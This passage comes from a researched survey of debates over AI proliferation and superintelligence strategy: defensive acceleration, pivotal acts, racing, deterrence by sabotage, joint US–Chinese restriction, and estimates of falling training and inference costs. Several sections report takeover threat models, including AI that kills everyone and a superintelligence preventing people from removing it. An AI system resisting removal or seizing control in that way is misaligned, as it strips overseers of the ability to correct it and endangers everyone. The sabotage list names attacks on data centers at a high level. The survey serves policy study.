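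With this fallback, Buterin concedes that defense alone may not be enough. He also accepts that people can slow frontier AI for a while, because the most capable AI needs industrial hardware. His proposed pause is much weaker than the halt MIRI wants, since between 1% and 10% of computing power would stay available and the pause would end after a year or two, whether or not anyone had learned to build superintelligence safely.

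Buterin calls both liability and the soft pause temporary stopgaps because he thinks a laptop will probably be able to do anything today's supercomputers can in about five years. He cites no measurement for the five-year figure. His plan therefore depends on the defenses eventually being good enough. Nielsen is less dismissive of restrictions that some people will evade. He compares a ban to the locks on a house, which won't stop a determined burglar but are still worth having.

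How much a pause achieved would depend on how people used it. Buterin believes a year of work with wartime urgency can be worth a hundred years of complacency. Yet he has complained that governments neglected air filtering and let vaccine programs stall after the COVID-19 emergency, although the measures he wanted would have cost at most $5 billion.

### The reply to *AI 2027* and the debate with Guillaume Verdon

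In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo and co-authors published *AI 2027*, a scenario with two endings, one in which the United States races to stay ahead of China and AI kills everyone. Buterin (2025), in *My response to AI 2027*, argued that killing everyone would be much harder than the scenario suggests, whether the AI used biology, hacking or persuasion. By 2029, people in the scenario can expect cures for cancer and even aging. Buterin reasoned that people with such technology could also build far better defenses than exist today. He agreed that many of his countermeasures would be unrealistic to deploy quickly today, but the scenario is set in a world with more advanced technology.

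The AI safety researcher Abram Demski objected in an online comment that a superintelligence would probably find a better method than any that people can think of. If so, showing that each known method might fail proves little. Buterin's reply also assumes that defenders have powerful AI that is loyal to them, which they would not have if all the leading systems shared the same flaw. His own warning from 2023 that the strongest AI may pull far ahead of the rest also counts against his assumption that both sides would be evenly matched. More time would help the defenders, however. According to *shanzson AI 2027 timeline*, Kokotajlo agreed that people could develop more defensive technology if AI advanced more slowly than in the scenario.

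Buterin also defended the idea against an accelerationist in a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* (2026), a podcast episode released in March. His opponent was Guillaume Verdon, founder of the company Extropic, who uses the name Beff Jezos online and champions effective accelerationism (e/acc), the view that people should advance technology as fast as possible. Verdon argued, according to the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC's news page, that accelerating technology broadly is itself the best protection against monopoly. Buterin had already replied to this view in *d/acc*. He wrote that where attacking is easier than defending, spreading power widely leaves a constant risk of catastrophe. It also gives someone the chance to pose as everyone's protector and take control permanently.

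The two men also discussed whether to slow AI down. Coinlive, a cryptocurrency news site, reported that Buterin would feel safer if human-level AI arrived in eight years instead of four. He considered a four-year delay worthwhile and a 400-year delay unacceptable, but questioned whether humanity can choose the slower path.

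## 2022 to 2025: other conclusions drawn from inevitable spread

Buterin wanted people to respond to the spread of AI by building defenses. Others who expected it to spread wanted the first developer to disarm all the rest, the United States to stay well ahead of China, or rival governments to sabotage each other's most dangerous projects. Still others hoped that the United States and China would jointly keep powerful AI from everyone else. The expectation that AI will spread does not favor any one of these plans, so each depends on some further premise.

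### Pivotal acts

In June 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, published *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would kill everyone. AGI is AI that does every kind of mental work at least as well as the most competent people. Yudkowsky wrote that people can't simply decide not to build it, because suitable chips are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better algorithms. He predicted that two years after the leading developer became able to destroy the world, five others would be able to too. If all the powerful developers held back together, he wrote, they would gain time, but weaker ones would keep getting closer unless progress in both hardware and software halted completely across the whole Earth.

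Yudkowsky argued that building a first AGI that was safe because it was weak would achieve little if a less careful company built a stronger one six months later. He concluded that the first developer would have to use its AGI for a "pivotal act" that stopped all the others. His example, which he did not advocate, was destroying every graphics processor (the kind of chip used to train AI) in the world. He offered it as a slight overestimate of the power such an act would take. An AI that powerful could also kill everyone if it had the wrong goals, so its makers would have to get those goals right on the first dangerous attempt. Yudkowsky thought nobody was on course to do so.

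The AI researcher Andrew Critch had answered the same reasoning two months earlier, in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022), after hearing it from dozens of people. He agreed that AGI could cause human extinction, and that if the first AGI were safe and the world let other projects continue, one of them would probably end in disaster. But he saw no reason why the first developer had to stop the other projects by itself. He argued that a company will probably develop other surprising capabilities before it reaches AGI, and can demonstrate them to influential outsiders who had doubted they were possible. Those outsiders can then help regulate everyone.

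Critch argued that merely intending to carry out a pivotal act does harm. Employees change jobs, so rival companies would hear of the plan. The rivals would fear for their equipment and even their physical safety, and would take more risks to avoid being the ones shut down. The company itself would have to hire people who accept a hostile stance toward the rest of the world, and once they had a powerful technology, they would feel pressure to use it before anyone could stop them. Critch wanted humanity to have ways of disabling hardware in an emergency, such as devices that emit an electromagnetic pulse, but he objected to AI developers planning to build and use them. In a follow-up that June, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, he proposed spreading the work over many people and institutions, which would require more coordination but less extreme risk-taking.

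One commenter replied that people who favor pivotal acts have usually given up on persuading institutions such as the United Nations, and that "'Humanity should do X' is not a plan." The two sides differ mainly on this point. The bill that Sanders and Casar have since introduced in Congress shows that some legislators can be persuaded, but it is far from a worldwide halt. Another commenter asked why the first safe AGI could not protect people directly, for instance by supplying vaccines against new viruses. This idea is close to Buterin's conclusion. The discussion then turned to whether attacking is easier than defending.

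### Racing to stay ahead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, applied similar reasoning to countries in *Situational Awareness* (2024), a book-length manuscript. He expected AGI as early as 2027. Kannegieter (2024), writing in Lawfare, thought this forecast relied on assumptions that needed more scrutiny. Aschenbrenner argued that AGI would soon lead to superintelligence, which would compress decades of military research into a few years. To show how much a lead of decades matters in war, he cited the 1991 Gulf War, in which American-led forces had weapons 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's. They won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq lost more than 3,000.

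He considered a safety treaty "fanciful" because any government that took AGI seriously enough to fear it would also see that a rival a few months ahead might stay ahead permanently, so each would be tempted to cheat. In the nuclear arms cuts of the 1980s, by contrast, the United States and the Soviet Union each kept thousands of warheads, so neither could gain much by secretly building a few more. If both had cut to zero, a small secret arsenal would have been decisive. He thought a ban on superintelligence would resemble cutting to zero.

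Aschenbrenner hoped the United States and its allies could build a lead of about two years, then use some of it, perhaps six months, to slow down and make the AI safe. He thought a lead of only two months would leave no time to slow down. Once the United States was clearly going to win, he proposed that it offer China a share of the benefits and a promise not to interfere in China's affairs, in exchange for rules against further spread.

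This plan fits awkwardly with the idea that AI will spread regardless, because the faster someone expects followers to catch up, the less reason they have to think a race can be won. Aschenbrenner expected China to catch up by building more power plants and by stealing algorithms or weights, but he thought better security at American laboratories could prevent the theft. If it can't, there will be no two-year lead to use. In April 2025 Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, estimated that China was only about six months behind and judged that it could very likely steal an American model if it wanted to.

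Aschenbrenner's partial answer was that accelerating progress would widen a lead, as Buterin also thought. In an "intelligence explosion", where AI systems improve AI, a lead of a few months might be decisive. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubted this. A country might be able to dominate a rival fifteen steps behind but not one a single step behind, and a rival that can steal or distill models may never fall fifteen steps behind. AI companies were generally thought to be at level two or three on a five-level security scale, where the highest level means withstanding a determined effort by a leading state. A very rapid explosion would also make the leading country more likely to lose control of its own AI, in which case no country would win.

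### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expected other governments to stop anyone who tried to win such a race. A state about to build superintelligence would endanger its rivals whether or not it kept control of the system, so they would disable the project before it was finished. Hendrycks and colleagues call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

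They list the possible attacks in order of severity:

1. Spies read the developer's messages and learn which projects to target.
2. Insiders or hackers secretly damage training data or weights, or make chips fail more often.
3. Open cyberattacks hit a data center's cooling or its power supply.
4. Missiles or other weapons destroy the data center or its power plant.
5. The attacker threatens targets that have nothing to do with AI.

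Defending against such attacks would be difficult. Putting a data center underground, for example, could make construction take three to five times as long. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to state in advance what would provoke an attack, to place data centers far from cities, and to accept inspections so that nobody bombs one that only serves ordinary customers. They think the project most worth stopping is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to build their successors. In their example, 10,000 copies of an AI researcher each work 100 times as fast as a human. Even if overall progress became only ten times as fast, a decade of progress would take a year.

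They reject a voluntary moratorium because militaries want the capabilities it would forbid, and because a treaty without verification or the threat of force would be "toothless". Yet this kind of deterrence, if it worked, would also postpone superintelligence, so it has something in common with the halt backed by force that Yudkowsky proposed in *TIME* in 2023. According to MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), he wanted the countries in an international agreement to be willing to bomb a data center that violated it.

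Most critics asked whether the threats would work. Wildeford and Delaney listed seven features that made nuclear deterrence effective and found four missing for AI and three uncertain. For instance, a missile launch is unmistakable, whereas AI improves in small steps, none of which clearly justifies an attack. The attacker would also have to consider retaliation, as the United States declared in 2018 that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) added that governments would find it harder to observe each other's progress than the plan assumes.

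MIRI accepted that states would act to stop a rival from building superintelligence, but doubted that sabotage could do more than slow the rival down. Developers watch a model's performance closely during training and can go back to an earlier saved copy if someone tampers with it. Even the Stuxnet computer worm, a famous success, probably damaged only about 11% of the Iranian centrifuges it could have reached. In the war games that MIRI's analyst had seen, the American and Chinese teams regularly sabotaged each other's projects, and both projects continued at a slower pace. The threat of delay may not deter a government that believes its survival depends on winning. To deter that government, its rival would have to threaten something worse, with a greater risk of war.

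Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, replied that the comparison with nuclear retaliation is wrong because their plan is to stop a project before it succeeds, as the United States has tried to do with Iran's nuclear program. The attacker therefore doesn't need to survive a first strike or even identify itself. They also argued that threats can work without an exact threshold. American generals have never specified which cyberattack would bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested the limit. Sabotage doesn't have to stop a project permanently, they wrote, because it would force a reckless government to spend money on protection, and the plan is meant to hold only for some years, until governments can agree on verification.

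The reply deals well with the nuclear comparison but is less convincing about how long deterrence could last, because cheaper AI weakens both treaties and the threat of sabotage. As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out, a developer might eventually be able to pass today's frontier without a large data center, leaving its rivals with no obvious target. MIRI proposes drawing the line much earlier, at the factories that make advanced chips or at large concentrations of computing power. These are easier to monitor, but stopping development there would prevent advanced AI altogether, which brings the plan close to the halt that MIRI wants.

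It is also unclear whether governments would carry out the threat. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over what looks like harmless research. Many officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until very late. An attack would become more likely if an intelligence explosion were visibly under way. The United States has risked nuclear war before, over the Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962.

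### Joint restriction by the United States and China

Some people who expect AI to become cheap draw almost the opposite conclusion from Buterin's. They want the United States and China to agree that nobody else may have AI capable of designing weapons of mass destruction, and to enforce this together. They think defensive acceleration would fail because too many people would have such AI, and some of the weapons it designed would be cheap to make and harder to stop than to use. They believe powerful AI spreads by default, but that governments could prevent its spread if they intervened heavily enough.

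Their main evidence is that the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated to limit the spread of nuclear and later biological weapons, although they were more hostile to each other than the United States and China are now. They also point to 1989, when President George H. W. Bush's administration kept up secret contacts with Chinese leaders after the killings around Tiananmen Square, despite public anger at home. But the Soviet Union broke the ban on biological weapons on a large scale, and secret contacts are much easier to arrange than inspections of data centers.

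Supporters worry most about speed, because officials might be taken by surprise or chipmakers might lobby successfully against controls. The plan would also leave each government in sole charge of the most powerful AI on its territory, which is the concentration of power that Buterin fears. The proposed safeguard, borrowed from nuclear weapons, is to require so many people to take part in any use of the AI that a small group could not seize it. Someone who trusts this safeguard but distrusts the available defenses has good reason to prefer joint restriction to defensive acceleration, even if they agree with Buterin about how AI spreads.

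Hendrycks and colleagues also want to keep dangerous AI from terrorists, and Aschenbrenner hoped for a similar regime after an American victory. Joint restriction differs from his plan mainly in timing, because the two governments would have to agree before either had won.

### When a belief in inevitability makes itself true

People who argue for racing assume that the other side will race whatever they do. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that this assumption could become a self-fulfilling prophecy. If a government speeds up because it expects its rival to, the rival has a reason to speed up too, and each can then cite the other as proof that nobody can stop.

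Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe the choice of whether to race as a game between two countries. In the version that supports racing, each country gets 3 points if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Racing is then the better choice whatever the rival does, as in Grace's arms race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think these payoffs are wrong. They lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, because the winner may not be able to dominate anyone, and the payoff for both racing from 2 to 1, because a race is dangerous.

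That change alone does not make restraint the better choice. If the rival holds back, a country gets 3 either way, and if the rival races, it gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Restraint is better only if it makes the rival more likely to hold back too. If racing were certain to provoke the rival into racing, it would yield 1 point, and holding back would yield more on average if the chance of the rival also holding back were above one in three. (The exact figure means little, since Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum care only about the order of the payoffs.) The disagreement is therefore largely about how much one country's conduct influences the other's.

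Some evidence suggests that China was not bound to race. In mid-2025 Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum judged that there was no true race to AGI. Governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between countries, and developers were publishing the weights of many leading models. In October 2026 Rendall and colleagues still judged that China did not appear determined to race to superintelligence.

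American officials and companies had nevertheless been citing a race for years. In 2024, a congressional commission on China recommended that the government set up a program like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. OpenAI opposed some regulations, arguing that they would help China. Aschenbrenner wrote about what would happen "if and when" the Chinese government recognized the importance of AGI, and he expected rapid advances in AI and trillion-dollar investments in data centers to bring that about. By his account, a faster American program could help create the competitor it was supposed to beat. Critch had described the same effect among companies, where a plan to shut down rivals makes them hurry.

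This reply doesn't address companies' competition for customers, which would continue even if both governments lost interest in superintelligence. It also doesn't apply to models whose weights are already public. Restraint is worse than racing if the rival can't be influenced, so a government would want a way to check what the rival was doing before relying on the argument.

The table compares the plans with defensive acceleration. The last column gives evidence that would count heavily against the added premise.

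| Plan | Its version of the shared premise | Added premise | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive acceleration | Restrictions can delay the spread of AI but not prevent it | Defenses will be good enough in time | A widely available means of attack that no affordable defense can stop |
| Pivotal act | Others can build dangerous AI within about two years of the first developer | The first developer can control its AI at the first attempt, and nobody else will stop the others | Effective regulation by governments, or a first developer that loses control |
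| Racing | China will build or steal what the United States could build | The leader can keep a long lead and control what it builds | Followers that stay within months of the leader, or a leader that loses control |
| Deterrence by sabotage | Rival states will pursue superintelligence despite any voluntary pause | Each side can detect and disable the other's project, and is willing to | Training that is hidden or dispersed enough to survive sabotage |
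| Joint US–Chinese restriction | AI becomes cheap and leaks unless governments intervene heavily | Defenses will fail against many attackers, and the two governments can agree and enforce the rules in time | Defenses that hold, or training so cheap that nobody can police it |

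## 2023 to 2026: how fast a given AI capability gets cheaper

Racing, sabotage and defensive acceleration all depend on how long a new capability stays too expensive for most developers. Researchers agree that the cost of matching an existing model falls quickly, but they disagree about the rate. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, a paper from MIRI, cites estimates that the training compute needed for a given capability falls by anywhere from 3× to 60× a year. (A fall of 3× a year means that a developer needs a third as much compute after one year and a ninth as much after two.)

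### Why the largest developers get there first

Training gets cheaper because chips and algorithms improve. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) reports, for example, that training a program to sort photographs into categories with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

Pilz and colleagues write a model's performance as p = f_a(f_h(i)), where i is the money a developer spends on compute. The function f_h converts money into arithmetic operations, and f_a converts operations into performance. As both functions improve, a given level of performance costs less, so more people can afford it. They call this the access effect. The same improvements also let a developer train a better model for the same money, which they call the performance effect.

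They illustrate the two effects with a large company, a smaller company and an individual, each with a fixed budget. At first nobody can train a model with some "Capability X". As efficiency improves, the large company reaches it first, then the smaller company, and finally the individual. By the time the individual does, the large company is far beyond X.

If a capability is dangerous, a few large developers will usually discover it first, and governments know who they are. Those developers may also be able to use their better models for defense, for instance by finding software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. But a small laboratory could be the first to build a specialized tool that helps people design pathogens, because such a tool might take little compute to train. An early version of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a thousandth of the training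 compute of GPT-3, a language model from the same year.

Having a better model doesn't guarantee a defense either. Pilz and colleagues warn that even a very capable protein model may not find a cure for a toxic agent that someone designed with a weaker one. In some fields, performance also reaches a ceiling, and followers can catch up. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so further improvement adds little. The leader can still run more copies of its model, but they are no better than anyone else's. Pilz and colleagues therefore want governments to prepare defenses and be ready to restrict capabilities that strongly favor attackers.

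The example assumes that budgets stay constant, that everyone has the same algorithms, and that people can use only the models they train themselves. But the leaders have increased their budgets much faster than others. GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million in computing to train, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million. Leading developers have also stopped publishing many of their methods. Both changes widen the gap between the leaders and everyone else. Published or stolen weights narrow it, and can spread a capability long before it becomes cheap to train.

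### How much less training compute the same performance takes

The best-known estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Anson Ho and colleagues. They fitted a statistical model of how performance depended on training resources and date, using hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023. The compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, or fell roughly 3× a year. The total gain over the period was about 22,000×. The estimate covers only pre-training, so it misses any gains from post-training.

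The statistical model also treated every developer as having equally good methods at any given time. Parker Whitfill argued that this false assumption could bias the result substantially in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower. Ho later called the argument "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

Aaron Scher of MIRI's governance team reported a much higher figure in December 2025, in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. He studied how quickly later developers can match a capability once someone has reached it, which is the question that matters most for proliferation. He used models from 2023 to 2025 and an index that averages their scores on ten benchmarks. For each of several index scores, he fitted a line through the models that had reached it with less training compute than any before them. The required compute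 fell by a median of 16× a year. An average that gave more weight to the scores he trusted most was 57×, which he rounded to 60×.

The rates for individual scores ranged from about 2× to 30,000× a year, and a critic in the online discussion said this spread showed that the method was unreliable. The critic also suspected that the result depended on two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. Their developers were widely believed to have made up for poor methods with huge amounts of compute, so any efficient model that later matched them would look like a breakthrough. Scher reran the analysis without the two models and again got a median of 16×, with an average of 44×. The critic then withdrew the objection about those models.

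Other objections remained. Later developers are more likely to have tuned their models to the benchmarks or trained them on leaked test questions. Later models also tend to reason at length before they answer, which saves training compute but uses more compute for each answer. Scher always picked the model with the least compute, so a single underestimate of a model's compute could set the trend. An early version of the analysis gave about 200× for this reason, until he corrected the data.

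Scher's own best guess was about 20× for the following year, not 60×, with an 80% chance that the true figure would lie between 2× and 200×. The critic agreed that 3× was too low for catching up, and made a forecast for one score that implied a fall of about 13× over the year. Their forecasts were close, though they disagreed about how much the data could prove.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, published the same month, arrived at about 6×. Benchmarks become too easy within a few years, which makes it hard to compare old models with new ones. They got around this by using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 overlapping benchmarks to place all the models on a single scale of capability. They then assumed that

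C = k log F + b,

where C is a model's capability, F is its training compute, k is how much capability rises with compute, and b is the quality of the developer's methods. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for the same capability falls by a factor of exp(Δb/k). They estimated Δb at 0.297 and k at 0.168, which gives about 6.

This result depends heavily on k, which they could estimate from only 12 models, all from three generations of Meta's Llama. The result is 4× with k from Llama 2 alone and 20× with k from Llama 3.1 alone. Across the three generations, the plausible range runs from 1× (no progress) to 50×. As a check, they tried a method close to Scher's and got a median of 10×, with results from 2× to 400×. They considered it less reliable because each line went through so few models. Scher replied that relying on three families of models was worse.

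In early 2026 Ho reviewed all these estimates for Epoch AI's newsletter. His best guess was that the compute needed for a given capability falls about 10× a year once post-training is included, with an 80% chance that the figure is between 2× and 50×. The requirement probably does fall several times over each year, but it seems nobody can yet say whether the rate is closer to 3× or 20×.

### Better data and distillation

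Ho thinks much of this progress came from better training data rather than from algorithms in the ordinary sense. He compared OpenAI's GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years later. At 10× a year, methods would have become a million times more efficient between the two, but the models' designs don't differ enough to explain that. Developers used to train on whatever text they could collect from the web. Now they filter it, add text written by other models, and spend billions of dollars a year on examples and practice tasks.

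Distillation can save even more. In an early demonstration, a student model called DistilBERT kept 97% of its teacher's abilities and took about 3% of the compute. But researchers usually count only the student's compute, even though the student could not have learned with so little compute without a teacher that someone had already trained. Part of the measured fall is therefore a saving available only to developers who come later.

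Ho, Denain and colleagues left distilled models out of their main estimate for this reason. Scher thinks they belong in any measure of catching up, since existing models will by default help to train later ones. Including them made little difference to Ho and colleagues' estimate, which came out at about 5×. But that comparison is not very informative, since developers often don't disclose whether they used distillation. If distillation accounts for much of the fall, leading developers could slow their followers somewhat by restricting who can collect their models' answers.

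### What it costs to use a model

Barnett notes that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialized chips, while running it takes only a few. The relevant price for someone who wants to misuse an existing model is therefore the price of running it.

In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, written for Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill. The price fell 47% a quarter, or 13× a year. In January 2025, for example, an OpenAI model scored 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model did as well for 0.04 cents, about 725 times less. By their comparison, the price of AI has fallen four times as fast as the price of DNA sequencing did.

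The 13× figure, often quoted as a measure of technical progress, also reflects competition, the cost of chips and any losses a company accepts to win customers. *The Price of Progress* found that prices fell 5× to 10× a year. It tried to separate out these other influences by looking only at open models and then removing the effect of cheaper hardware, which left a fall of about 3× a year. The rate also varies by test. In another study that *The Price of Progress* cites, the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5× a year on one set of mathematics problems but only 3.2× on another.

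Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found a much slower fall. Zhu collected about 21,000 posted prices for more than 3,000 models and used benchmark scores to adjust for quality. The adjusted price fell by about half each year over 2025 and 2026. But the price of a completed task stopped falling, because companies charge by the token (a word or part of a word) and models that reason step by step use enough extra tokens to cancel the saving. Zhu's figures are sensitive to the choice of benchmarks. Leaving out those whose questions may have leaked into training data barely changed the ranking of the models, but it changed the estimated annual decline, which was 0.73 on a logarithmic scale, by 0.49.

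The 13× and 2× figures probably differ because Roodman and Bye followed the cheapest model that could reach a fixed score, while Zhu followed prices across the market. Attackers can also choose the cheapest model, so the 13× figure may be the better guide to what they will pay. But test questions are a poor substitute for the long tasks an attacker has to complete.

A model can be cheaper to train than its predecessor and still cost more to use. Scher compared two models that the Chinese company Alibaba released seven and a half months apart. The later one took about an eleventh of the training compute and scored higher on a test. But it wrote about seven times as much text while answering the questions, and he estimated that the whole test cost $38 to run, compared with $3.40 for the earlier model. Scher thinks such costs rarely matter for misuse, because most attackers could afford them.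 In one study, AI produced working attacks on software for about $24 each. Scher's critic replied that the costs do matter for the hardest tasks models can currently do.

| Source | What falls | Models or period | Fall per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pre-training compute | 2012–2023 | 3× | 1.5–64× (with updated data) |
| Scher | Training compute to catch up | 2023–2025 | 16× (median) or 60× (weighted average) | 2–200× around a best guess of 20× |
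| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Training compute | 179 models | 6× | 1–50× |
| Ho's review for Epoch AI | Training compute, including post-training | Earlier studies | 10× (best guess) | 2–50× |
| *The Price of Progress* | Price of reaching a benchmark score | Frontier models | 5–10× | Not comparable |
| Roodman and Bye | Cheapest price of reaching a benchmark score | Past five years | 13× | 7–19×, depending on the test |
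| Zhu | Posted prices, adjusted for quality | 2025–2026 | About 2× | No fall per completed task |

### From $100 million to $1 million

Suppose a dangerous capability first appears in a model that costs $100 million to train, and many more groups could afford it at $1 million. If the cost falls by a constant factor r each year, it reaches $1 million after ln(100)/ln(r) years. In the second column below, the cost falls only because of efficiency gains. The third column adds cheaper chips, using the estimate in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) that a dollar buys about 1.3× as much compute each year.

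| Annual fall in training compute | Years from $100 million to $1 million | Years if chips also improve 1.3× a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | 4.2 | 3.4 |
| 6× | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| 16× | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| 60× | 1.1 | 1.1 |

If the rate stayed constant, a further fall to $10,000, which many individuals could afford, would take the same amount of time again. The uncertainty about efficiency matters far more than the improvement in chips. Four years might be long enough to replace much of the insecure software in a country's hospitals and power plants, but one year almost certainly would not be.

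For the same reason, governments would have to keep lowering the limit set by a treaty on training compute. Barnett expects such limits to become unworkable at some point if algorithms keep improving, for example if a single consumer graphics chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

These figures cover only the compute for the final training run. A developer also has to pay skilled researchers and may run many experiments first. Pilz and colleagues point out that training with large amounts of compute is a difficult engineering problem, so $1 million would not by itself give a criminal group the capability.

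### Why past rates may not hold

All these estimates use benchmark scores or similar tests. Nobody has measured how quickly it gets cheaper to train a model that can help a novice attack a power grid. If developers improve fastest at whatever the benchmarks test, the cost of training a model with a dangerous skill may fall more slowly than these estimates suggest. Ho thinks this should make people only slightly more skeptical of the fast estimates, because models also improve to some extent at tasks outside the tests.

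The rate may also not be constant. Roodman and Bye found that the price of reaching a given score falls 75× a year at first but only 4.7× a year two years later. They suggest that companies can briefly charge extra for a new level of performance, until competitors reach it. Training costs need not follow the same path as prices, but the finding is still a reason not to assume that the rate in a capability's first few months will last for several years.

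The most direct evidence against a single rate comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), who tried to find out which inventions had produced the 22,000× gain of 2012 to 2023. They trained small language models with and without particular improvements and measured how much compute each one saved. Most saved less than half the compute. Together, the improvements they tested made training less than 10 times as efficient, and others they estimated from earlier research added less than another factor of 10, which left most of the gain unexplained.

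Gundlach and colleagues then compared the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, with the older design it replaced. The older design needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. The transformer's advantage grew with the size of the training run. Extending the trend to 2023 budgets, they could account for a gain of about 3,360×. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain came from two changes that help more in larger runs: the transformer and a better division of compute between model size and the amount of training data. For a very small training run, they estimated that progress over the whole period might have amounted to only 20×.

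If this is right, large developers have gained much more from new algorithms than small ones. That matters to advocates of a halt because it suggests that a cap on compute would also slow the improvement of algorithms. It also affects the $100 million example. Each improvement shrinks the training run, so if future improvements also help smaller runs less, the cost would fall more slowly as it approached $1 million.

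The evidence for this is thin. Gundlach and colleagues trained models with at most 29 million parameters, while frontier models have hundreds of billions or more. As Ho points out, they extrapolated their trend across about five orders of magnitude of compute to reach the budgets of real developers. They also did not test better data, reasoning or other forms of post-training. Ho notes that models improved a good deal in 2025 without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale. Ho and colleagues wanted to check whether efficiency improves faster at larger scales but had too little data.

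The finding that so much of the progress came from two changes is also a reason to expect progress in bursts. Costs might fall slowly for years, then drop sharply when someone finds a successor to the transformer. The average rate over the past decade would be little help in predicting such a drop.

Progress could speed up if AI systems take over AI research. Ho doubts that this would make efficiency rise dramatically, because the systems would still need compute to test their ideas. Even so, he sees about a 15% chance that efficiency would improve by something like 100,000-fold within a year once the research is automated. At that rate, the cost of a capability would fall from $100 million to $1 million in under five months.

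## 2024 to 2025: stopping the frontier versus stopping the spread

As a capability gets cheaper to develop, any rule meant to keep it from dangerous people has to cover more developers. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi et al., 2024) cites figures showing that by 2024, 29 organizations had trained 56 models with more compute than GPT-3, which OpenAI trained in 2020. Over the next year, policy researchers argued about which restrictions could still work despite this trend.

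### Reducing the harm from AI that has already spread

Bernardi and colleagues divide the path to harm into five stages. A developer creates a capability, the capability spreads to users, someone uses it dangerously, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm has wider effects. Most proposals for managing advanced AI act on the first two stages, for example by training a model to refuse some requests or limiting who can use it. Adaptation acts on the later stages, reducing the expected damage from a given capability at a given level of spread.

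Adaptation can take three forms, which the paper illustrates with a criminal who uses AI to write deceptive emails to a company's staff. Avoidance makes the attack harder or riskier to attempt. The company might hide its employees' contact details, and the government might threaten punishment. Defense makes an attempt less likely to succeed. The company might teach employees to recognize such emails and let few of them open sensitive files. Remedy limits the damage from a successful attack. The company might keep some false documents on its servers to mislead anyone who gets the stolen files. If the target were a power grid, remedies would include backup generators for hospitals and practice in restarting the grid.

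Bernardi and colleagues want adaptation to complement restrictions, much as countries both cut carbon emissions and prepare for a warmer climate. They admit that adaptation can be slow. Governments, for example, took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely known.

The framework fits misuse better than loss of control, although Bernardi and colleagues also apply it to a future in which institutions gradually hand important decisions to AI. Their suggestions include requiring human approval for some decisions and removing harmful AI systems from critical roles. These measures would work only while people could still remove the systems, and MIRI expects a superintelligence to prevent people from doing so.

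They also observed that some restrictions should last longer than others. A limit on an absolute level of capability would apply to smaller and smaller developers, and perhaps one day to individual citizens. A limit on the most advanced systems at any given time might remain feasible.

### The plan to keep dangerous AI from terrorists

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang put much more weight on restriction. Their 2025 strategy is to deter rival governments from building superintelligence and to keep the most dangerous AI away from terrorists and small hostile states. They point to Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with limited expertise that released sarin gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,000. They argue that a similar group could do far more damage with AI to guide it.

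Hendrycks and colleagues would let a technology spread freely if it helps defenders more than attackers. They would restrict it if it favors attackers and could cause catastrophic harm, and they put AI for biology and for attacks on infrastructure in this second group. A cure takes longer to develop than a pathogen takes to spread. Power and water companies may leave known software flaws unrepaired for years because their systems can't be interrupted or the software's maker has gone out of business.

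Their plan has three parts:

- **Chip security.** Governments would track advanced AI chips the way they track enriched uranium. Sellers would need licenses that name the buyer, and inspectors would check that the chips were still where the buyer had declared them. A chip could also estimate its own location from signal delays and shut down if someone moved it to a forbidden country.
- **Information security.** Developers would protect model weights and research ideas from terrorists and disloyal employees. Governments would agree to ban the release of weights for any model as capable as an expert virologist.
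- **Model safeguards.** Developers would train models to refuse dangerous requests and would filter both questions and answers. Scientists with a legitimate need could get fuller access after an identity check.

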